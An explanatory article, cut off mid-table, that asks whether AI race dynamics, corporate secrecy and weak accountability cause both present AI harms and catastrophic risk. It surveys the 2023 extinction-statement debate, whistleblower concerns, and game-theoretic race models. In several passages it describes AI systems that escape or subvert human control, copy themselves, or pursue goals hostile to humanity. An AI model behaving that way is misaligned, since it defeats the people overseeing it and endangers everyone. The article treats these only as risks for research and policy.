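# Competition, Secrecy and Weak Accountability as Shared Causes of Present and Catastrophic AI Harms

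## The claim that present and catastrophic AI harms share causes

*Present harms are the damage that artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do*, such as wrongful fraud accusations, discrimination, or injury to chatbot users. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control, or damage on a comparable scale. Some researchers argue that both arise partly because companies race one another, disclose little, and answer to almost no one when things go wrong. If they are right, people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about extinction have reason to work together.

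Separate research communities formed around present and catastrophic AI harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes AI ethics as work on bias, misinformation, privacy, intellectual property and energy use, and AI safety as work on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. Many writers call the first set of concerns "near-term" and the second "long-term". Häggström proposes dropping both labels, because by 2024 many forecasts put the decisive advances less than ten years away. The two literatures still differ widely. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a comparison of their vocabularies, found that only the ethics papers discussed racial disparity or people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. Most work on interpreting the internal mechanisms of neural networks appeared only in the safety papers.

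### The dispute of 2023

The quarrel between the two communities became prominent in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* that other researchers objected that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

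A shorter, one-sentence statement followed on 30 May. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not mention present harms, but the press release called it crucial to address the effects people were already feeling, and the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), referred to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks".

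Critics still objected that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms, which is known as the *distraction argument*. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had made this argument two weeks before the statement, when they urged readers to recognise science fiction dressed up as science and to attend to today's problems. The day after the statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) added that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It argued that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

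In June the journal Nature joined in with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that Price and Connelly (2023) quoted in their reply that July, *Nature and the Machines*. Yet the editors also saw competition as dangerous, warning that a race to build AI-powered weapons was raising the risk of catastrophic conflict. They disagreed with the signatories about which catastrophe to fear from competition.

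According to Häggström, the distraction argument depends on whether attention to one field really reduces attention to the other, and on whether the catastrophic risk is real. A defender of the extinction statement can contest either point. Proponents of the common-cause reply leave both points aside and hold that the same conditions produce present and catastrophic harms, so people working on those conditions need not choose between the two.

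### Brauner and Chan's argument

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan (2023) made this reply at length in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME essay of 10 August. They were doctoral researchers, at Oxford and at the Montreal institute Mila, and had helped to write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. The distraction argument was the most common concern they had heard about the statement. They answered that the two problems "share a common core", and that treating them as rivals makes the common causes harder to address.

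Brauner and Chan name two root causes. One is that designers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Their example is a health-care algorithm that discriminated against Black patients because it treated past spending as a measure of medical need. In many such cases, they write, no company set out to build anything harmful. State-of-the-art systems need vast amounts of data and absorb the biases in it.

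The other root cause Brauner and Chan identify is competitive pressure combined with limited accountability, which often gives organisations a strong economic reason to deploy AI without sufficient safety checks. They cite Microsoft's hurried release of the Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax administration's use of AI risk profiles, which led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud. The Dutch example fits only partly, since a tax authority has no competitors, and Brauner and Chan attribute it to the pursuit of efficiency.

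Brauner and Chan write that many experts expect AI to outmatch people in persuasion, planning and the development of new technology. Organisations that face competitive pressure, and have little to fear if things go wrong, would then replace expensive human labour with AI. The same pressure pushes them to prioritise quick deployment over testing, to choose general systems over narrow ones that may be easier to control, and to give systems more autonomy. AI could come to run much of the economy and the armed forces. If designers still could not make systems behave as intended by then, systems pursuing goals at odds with humanity's could marginalise people or wipe them out. Brauner and Chan cite an estimate by Hinton that AI might broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to 20 years. They compare dealing with present and future AI harms to climate policy, which has to address air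 pollution and present disasters while preventing worse weather later.

In this argument, the catastrophe requires both causes, because competition leads people to hand over control and the unsolved design problem makes the handover fatal. Either cause alone can produce a present harm. Solving the design problem would therefore avert the catastrophe that Brauner and Chan describe, even if companies kept competing, but it would not stop an organisation from rushing out a system it knew to be faulty.

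They propose four remedies:

- Democratic oversight of computing power and data, for instance by having governments monitor large uses of computing power.
- Audits of AI companies by independent outsiders, with a standards body, national agencies to enforce compliance and an international organisation to set universal standards. Auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and in future they might catch a system that subverts human control or copies itself.
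- Human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI in very-high-risk roles such as lethal autonomous weapons.
- A shift of money from making AI smarter to making it safer and more transparent and to studying its social effects, with much more public funding for groups outside the industry.

These remedies address accountability and the design problem more directly than they address competition. The one that comes closest to slowing the race is the appeal to companies to spend less on making their systems smarter, but a company that did so alone would fall behind. Brauner and Chan also concede that work on ongoing harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction risk, though they do not say where. They conclude only that common root causes leave much room for cooperation.

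### Earlier and parallel versions

The wish to join the two fields predates the 2023 dispute. Häggström credits Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh with stressing the continuities between the fields in 2019. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, went further, proposing that some documented effects of AI already make an existential catastrophe more likely. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for a condition that raises the probability of such a catastrophe, or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. A great-power war is the standard example. They argue that AI shifts power between states, companies and citizens, and that the resulting sense of an arms race discourages international coordination and safety precautions.

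Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how a present effect of AI leads to catastrophe. Brauner and Chan make a related claim, that one condition produces both present harms and catastrophic risk. The difference matters in practice because repairing a present harm lowers the later risk if the harm contributes to it, but may not if the two only share a cause. For example, compensating families whom a tax office has wrongly accused does not remove whatever pressure produced the accusations.

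In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) link present harms to catastrophic ones both through a shared cause and through escalation. They sort catastrophic risks by source: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures, and rogue AIs that escape human control. The corporate race is a shared cause in their account, because they take Microsoft's launch of its chatbot as a sign of competition already at work and expect the same pressure to put unsafe and far more powerful systems on the market. They also trace how one source can feed another, as when a racing company saves money on information security, a model leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. In the cases of escalation, a present harm grows until it becomes catastrophic. Mass surveillance might lead to a totalitarian regime that no one can overthrow, and disinformation might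 lead to the loss of any shared picture of reality. Escalation links present harms to catastrophe, but it does not show that racing or weak accountability causes both.

Others started from policy. In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the extinction statement, issued a one-page brief called *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. It endorsed three measures that others had designed for present harms: legal liability for developers, regulatory scrutiny of how they build models and choose training data, and human power to override automated decisions. The first two came from the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's social effects, and the third from the European Union's draft AI Act. In August 2024 Helen Toner and Zachary Arnold, of the Georgetown research centre CSET, drew up a similar list for people on both sides, which included independent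 auditing, disclosure, incident tracking and liability. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written by a member of the safety community, argued in 2024 that both camps face a common opponent in the technology industry's lobbyists, which would be a reason to ally even if the harms had different causes.

Some critics of extinction talk reach a similar conclusion. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, argues that a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, but that researchers who tackle tangible present problems would help to guard against one anyway. Other critics still reject an alliance between the two camps. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp want accountability for present systems at the centre of the debate. They doubt that the two kinds of work can complement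 each other while one side ranks extinction above everything else.

In December 2023 Bristow and colleagues wrote, citing Brauner and Chan, that both camps want to address root causes including competitive pressures, limited accountability and the "control problem", the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want. A shared wish to address these conditions is not evidence that they cause the harms. The paper also reports disagreement about the conditions themselves. It lists as disputed whether a global race to build the most advanced AI exists, and it describes the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as arguably one of the root differences between the camps.

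Experts still make this claim. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 participants. In this type of survey, experts can revise their scores after reading one another's comments. The participants' comments link competition both to a chatbot that offered to write a user's suicide note and to catastrophes caused by cutting corners on safety.

### How secrecy joined the list

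Neither Brauner and Chan nor Bristow and colleagues name secrecy as a cause. Brauner and Chan's essay addresses it only through proposed remedies, which include having auditors look inside companies and spending more on making systems transparent. Mittelstadt and Wachter had touched on secrecy in May 2023, as an obstacle to measuring a present harm. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, they complained that nobody can be sure of AI's true environmental impact because the necessary data is not public.

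In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that linked company secrecy to risks ranging from deeper inequality to manipulation and misinformation to human extinction. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, the signatories argued, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking out. They added that ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it protects people who report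 illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. They blamed financial incentives to avoid oversight but did not mention a race. The claim about three causes therefore combines competition and weak accountability, from Brauner and Chan, with secrecy, from the employees. All of them argued from examples and their own experience, and did not compare companies that race or keep secrets with companies that do not.

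### The three drivers and how they interact

A *common driver* is a condition that makes both present and catastrophic harms more likely or more severe. A *separate root* is a cause that produces one kind of harm and would do so even without the common drivers. The three candidates for common driver are competition, secrecy and weak accountability.

*Race dynamics* are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or take less care, because rivals might get ahead. This definition leaves open whether the pressure does harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* instead defines competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe and error-prone releases, which makes it true by definition that races increase risk. Racing can also increase secrecy, because a company with close rivals has more trade secrets to protect. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about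 Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the employees' letter, defines trade secrets as information that another organisation could use to replicate a system, reducing the company's competitive advantage. He points out that companies also keep confidential some things that give no competitive advantage, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems, and rivalry does not explain this secrecy so easily.

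*Opacity* is the withholding of information about a system, its testing, its failures or its internal use from outsiders who could act on it. It can weaken accountability, because courts and regulators cannot respond to problems they don't know about. OpenAI's exit terms are an example. TechRepublic reported an allegation that staff who broke the company's non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreement could forfeit vested equity worth far more than their salaries. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company would change it. According to the whistleblower-support group AIWI, OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released most former employees from theirs, and Anthropic removed similar terms.

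*Accountability* means that courts, regulators or insurers can make those who cause harm explain it, pay for it or stop. Where it is weak, developers risk less by racing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a developer who follows rigorous safety procedures loses ground to a less scrupulous one. The less scrupulous developer keeps that lead only as long as nobody makes it pay for the damage it causes. Competition also gives companies an argument against accountability. Toner and Arnold describe technology companies and investors who oppose regulation by warning that it would hand leadership in AI to China.

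These links make the drivers hard to study separately. A company that races is likely to be secretive also, and if it causes harm, researchers cannot tell from that case alone which driver was responsible or whether the harm would have happened anyway.

### Four meanings of "common cause"

People who say that present harms and catastrophic risk share a cause may be making any of four claims, each needing a different kind of evidence.

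| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The driver is at work in both present harms and catastrophic risk | Records of what companies did and under what pressure |
| Removal | Without the driver, both would be smaller | Comparisons of similar situations with and without it |
| Largest cause | The driver contributes more to both than any other cause | A ranking of the driver against separate roots |
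| One remedy | A single measure would reduce both | The effect of that measure on each |

A factor can be necessary for a harm without being its main cause or a sensible target for prevention. No house would burn without oxygen, but investigators do not report it as the main cause of a fire, and building codes do not require its removal. Race dynamics could similarly be present wherever companies build AI, and necessary for some of the harm, yet be a poor guide to what went wrong in a particular case.

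Brauner and Chan say outright that present and catastrophic AI harms share causes. They also warn that more powerful systems will do more harm unless someone addresses those root causes, which implies that addressing them would reduce harm. They do not claim to have found the largest cause. They write of "several root causes" that contribute to "many instances" of harm, and one of the two they discuss is the technical problem of unreliable design. Hendrycks and colleagues make the AI race one of four categories of risk, and they regard controlling rogue AIs as a more technical problem than the other three. Showing that racing, secrecy and weak accountability are the largest cause would require weighing them against these technical problems, which neither group attempts.

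The one-remedy claim is the most useful to a legislator and the least dependent on the others. One remedy can work on two harms with different causes, as a seat belt protects against both drunk drivers and icy roads. The Center for AI Safety recommended that humans have the power to override automated decisions, which could stop a biased decision or a dangerous system whatever had caused either. Harms can also share a cause without sharing a remedy. A commenter on the forum post *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* writes that many analysts of existential risk wanted, at least at one time, to keep the number of AI developers small to reduce racing, but that this would concentrate power in a few companies and so make present harms worse.

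## Formal models of AI races

Competition, secrecy and weak accountability are hard to separate in real companies, but a formal model lets a researcher change one and hold everything else fixed. The researcher specifies what each developer wants, knows and can choose, then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Such a model can show that competition would make developers less careful under certain assumptions, but not whether real companies satisfy those assumptions.

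### A race in which safety costs speed

Many later models build on one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal AI & Society published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a *capability*, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Chance sets c between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
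- Each team chooses a *safety level*, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety costs a team one unit of speed.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. At enmity 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

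Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, since it has to make up the whole gap by cutting precautions. If it wins narrowly, it can expect a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

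s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later derived it as a special case of a broader model. They also found that the other team's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's. Unless the leader is already completely safe, this makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose if it were any safer.

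Disaster is most likely when the race is close and the teams are hostile. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8 at that lower enmity, the other team could win with a level just under 0.5, which is better for it than the 0.4 it could expect from losing. Shrinking the lead to 0.1 at enmity 1 raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

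Armstrong and colleagues also vary how much the teams know. Their formulas average over all the capabilities that chance might hand out, and for two teams they give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

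A larger µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, a result the paper calls the curse of too much information. Whether teams should also hide their capabilities from one another depends on the race. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too. If capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind.

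More competitors usually make disaster more likely. When capabilities are public and µ and enmity are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. But when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

Sharing the prize reduces the danger in this model by lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule that the winner must donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If every team valued those donations as highly as its own profits, pledging half the prize would halve the effective enmity. If enmity was 1 before the pledge, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 would then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

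These results assume that taking precautions slows a team down. If a precaution takes no extra time, the race gives a team no reason to skip it.

### When rivals can hold back

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, whereas AI companies can watch their rivals and change pace. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange. In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a law requiring it.

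In the second paper, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, below 1. There is no danger while safety knowledge can handle the more advanced firm's technology. Beyond that limit, both firms face a *hazard*, the probability per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard stays the same or grows as the technology gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

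Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of an endless race in one number, the *effective hazard*, and compare it with what the firms gain by racing. If both race instead of keeping to the safe speed g, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm slows to the safe speed alone, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. These two amounts mark the boundaries between three regions:

- When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. The extra growth is worth more to them than the danger costs them.
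- Between the two boundaries, the firms may either race or hold back. Both do better if both hold back, but a firm whose rival always races does best to race as well.
- When the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain restraint but not an unconditional race. The danger is now so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle region. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.345 if it races too, and 0.340 if it slows until the rival catches up. If the rival would respond by holding back, the leader would rather slow down. With the same technology and profits, the firms may therefore race or not, depending on what each expects of the other. In this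 region, giving each firm good reason to expect restraint from the other can stop the race without removing the rival or the prize.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make restraint easier to sustain. But if the technology starts out far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. AI companies build and use systems internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of an advance only after a delay. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g) times that delay, where g is the safe speed as a fraction of the maximum. If the safe speed is half the maximum, a six-month delay gives the cheating firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work before rivals can respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle region, firms can sustain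 restraint only if the delay is shorter than a certain limit. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance by having an evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each choose when to stop developing AI and cannot restart. The risk of disaster lasts only while at least one firm continues. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite level of technology, and rivalry raises that level. With one set of the paper's parameters, the firms stop at a level of about 1.0 when they split the market evenly regardless of their technology. When the firm with the better technology takes a larger share, the leading firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

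Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that doubt each other's rationality, each suspecting that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster. When it is high, two rational firms almost always stop, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Faster detection does not always help at those intermediate levels, because it gives each firm a reason to wait until it has seen the other stop. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

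### Whether a larger catastrophe deters racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, greater danger makes firms more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds no such effect for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. It assumes that whoever deploys AGI first gains nearly everything and that a catastrophe ruins the leader and the follower alike. In simplified form, suppose winning is worth V and each side's expected loss from catastrophe is D. Leading then yields V − D and following yields −D. The advantage of leading is V however large D is, so a greater catastrophe gives neither side a reason to wait.

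The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when one developer holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so a developer that waits gives up the prize without avoiding the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, which reduces the danger. Tan's conclusion applies best to a race already under way between opponents who expect no restraint from each other.

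Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find something similar in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they race even though each expects a net loss from achieving AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning could also explain why an executive might warn of extinction, keep building, and ask for regulation that binds everyone, though it doesn't show that any particular executive thinks this way.

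Tan also claims that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because they leave the prize for winning intact. If so, a run of present harms would not by itself make developers more cautious about catastrophe. Tan further argues that legal liability, if it deters unsafe deployment in advance, reduces both smaller and existential disasters, since both come from the same failure to align AI with human aims. This is a version of the one-remedy claim. However, this shared cause is a technical failure, and Tan assumes that it links the two kinds of disaster instead of deriving the link from the race. It also does not explain harms such as those from a biased screening tool that follows its instructions.

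### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster competing companies move than they would under a rule that bound them all. In the model, three AI laboratories divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, so in the main calculations delaying by an extra month reduces the total danger.

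Two forces make the labs move faster than is good for them as a group. One is competition for commercial leadership, in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality (an *externality* is a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the decision-maker). A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab weighs only its own share of the loss.

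A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. The lab's preference for earlier profits accounts for 0.25 points of that threshold, the externality for 0.5 and the contest for about 7.5. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint profits, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

The outcomes are far apart. The research shares and durations below assume that each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety.

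| Regime | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe, 5% on safety | Chance of catastrophe, 25% on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 53.6% |
| Separate choices, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Requiring every lab to spend 25% on safety lowers the risk in a race from 75% to 53.6%. Labs offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. Adding a common rule on research lowers the risk to 4.1%.

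The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The model's results are therefore comparisons with this starting point, not predictions of how fast real labs will go.

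The comparisons depend heavily on how dangerous the technology is. If a full-speed race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, the preference for early profits and the externality are enough to push labs past the assumed speed without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of catastrophe between 5% and 10%, although these estimates do not assume a full-speed race.

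The common rule is also not the best policy for society, because it leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the labs. If the rule could delay completion by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

Gan's calculation addresses both the removal claim and the largest-cause claim, within a model. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the probability from 75% to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%, or 44% in the less dangerous case. No single share is correct because each force amplifies the other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will speed up for a much smaller prize. Competition therefore does much of its damage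 in this model because each lab escapes most of the harm from its own speed, and a measure that made labs bear that harm would slow the race even with the prize still in place.

Adding rivals again increases the danger. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a fixed pool of resources is divided among the firms, a more fragmented industry also shifts resources from safety to speed.

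The two papers differ more on what one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals will slow down too. In Gan's main case, if one lab adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. Gan also finds that rivals may speed up when a lab slows slightly, if the prize is small relative to the rest of their business.

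### The White House Accord in Gan's model

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. It contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

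Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Making the four measures compulsory would not change that. The accord could still lower the risk by getting labs to take more care, and Gan uses the case of 25% spending on safety to indicate how much. If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would race faster, which would offset 26% to 34% of the benefit.

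Gan does not model how well the audits work. An auditor who found a dangerous flaw and persuaded the company to delay a release would reduce the risk, but the calculations leave this out. The analysis is therefore a stronger argument that the accord does not remove the incentive to hurry than that its audits will achieve little.

### What secrecy conceals, and from whom

These models seem to disagree about secrecy, largely because they differ in what information is at stake and who receives it. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, and Gan finds that publishing everything slows labs down.

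Emery-Xu and colleagues extend Armstrong's result by showing that knowing each other's positions affects rivals in two opposing ways. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn that they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. Armstrong's model is as decisive as possible, because the team with the higher score always wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues give luck a larger role, the race becomes safer if teams know each other's positions than if each knows only its own.

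Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and it quickly built up its own arsenal. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Openness had a similar effect in the space race. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close rival, and the United States sped up a satellite programme it had given low priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

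Fudenberg and Koh also study what rivals know about each other, but the firms in their model can act on this information repeatedly. Information that would only intensify a one-off contest can then help sustain restraint, because each firm quickly sees if the other stops holding back.

In Gan's model, if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead and the race disappears. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward together, so each lab takes the whole hazard of its own work into account and slows to the pace of the common rule. Delaying publication would give a lab a head start, and keeping research private would restore the incentive to hurry. Gan does not account for publication also giving foreign rivals the findings. The model also excludes people who might use the findings to do harm deliberately, because the catastrophe it considers is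 loss of control.

An outside auditor can report a weak safeguard to the company, its board or a regulator without telling rivals anything, including who is ahead in the race. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that companies are poor judges of their own precautions, partly because they want to deploy, and reports that third-party assessments have already uncovered problems that developers then fixed.

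Opacity, the possible common driver, concerns what outsiders such as regulators know. Armstrong's curse of too much information concerns only what competitors know, so it is no reason to withhold information from regulators or auditors. It does suggest that auditors should take some care over what they publish. In a close and decisive race, a public ranking of capabilities might encourage the leaders to cut corners on safety, whereas a report on their safeguards would not reveal their positions.

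### One disaster that hits everyone

In nearly all of these models, firms deciding how fast to go weigh only the growth or prize at stake and the risk of a single disaster that would harm every competitor. Fudenberg and Koh state that disaster matters to their firms only because it ends their profits. A false accusation of fraud or an injury to one chatbot user does not end an industry's profits, so firms like those in their model would ignore such harms whether or not they had rivals.

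The disaster in Armstrong's model could be extinction, but Bova and colleagues point out that it could also be an accident that led governments to ban the technology altogether. The model applies only to events that harm all the firms equally, so it does not cover a scandal that drives a careless company's customers to its competitors. The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is an exception to the shared disaster, because the risk falls on the player who takes it.

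Racing could still increase ordinary harms if the precautions that prevent a catastrophe also prevent smaller failures. Testing a model for longer before release might prevent both. But a limit on the speed of capability research might do little for people whom an existing system already treats unfairly, and Gan's common rule would even shift computing power towards serving customers with the systems that labs already have. Gan's labs serve customers, but their payoffs include neither the revenue from those customers nor any harm to them, so the model leaves out what a lab would lose if customers left after a bad experience or victims sued.

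## Market pressure and liability: which harms they correct

Competition can make a company less careful, but it can also make it more careful, because dissatisfied customers can leave only if a rival offers something better. Lawsuits can add pressure on behalf of people who are not customers. Whether either pressure works on an AI company depends largely on who gets hurt and how often.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sorts AI accidents along these lines to assess which ones insurers could help prevent. The article draws mostly on economic theory. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI products, which is a reason for some caution, although the company did not pay for the research.

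### Customer harm and third-party harm

*Customer harm* falls on a firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. *Third-party harm* falls on outsiders, who cannot. Trout also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cause more than $100 million of damage, and gives an AI example of each combination:

| | Customer harm | Third-party harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows bad advice from an AI model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces an outsider's copyrighted material |
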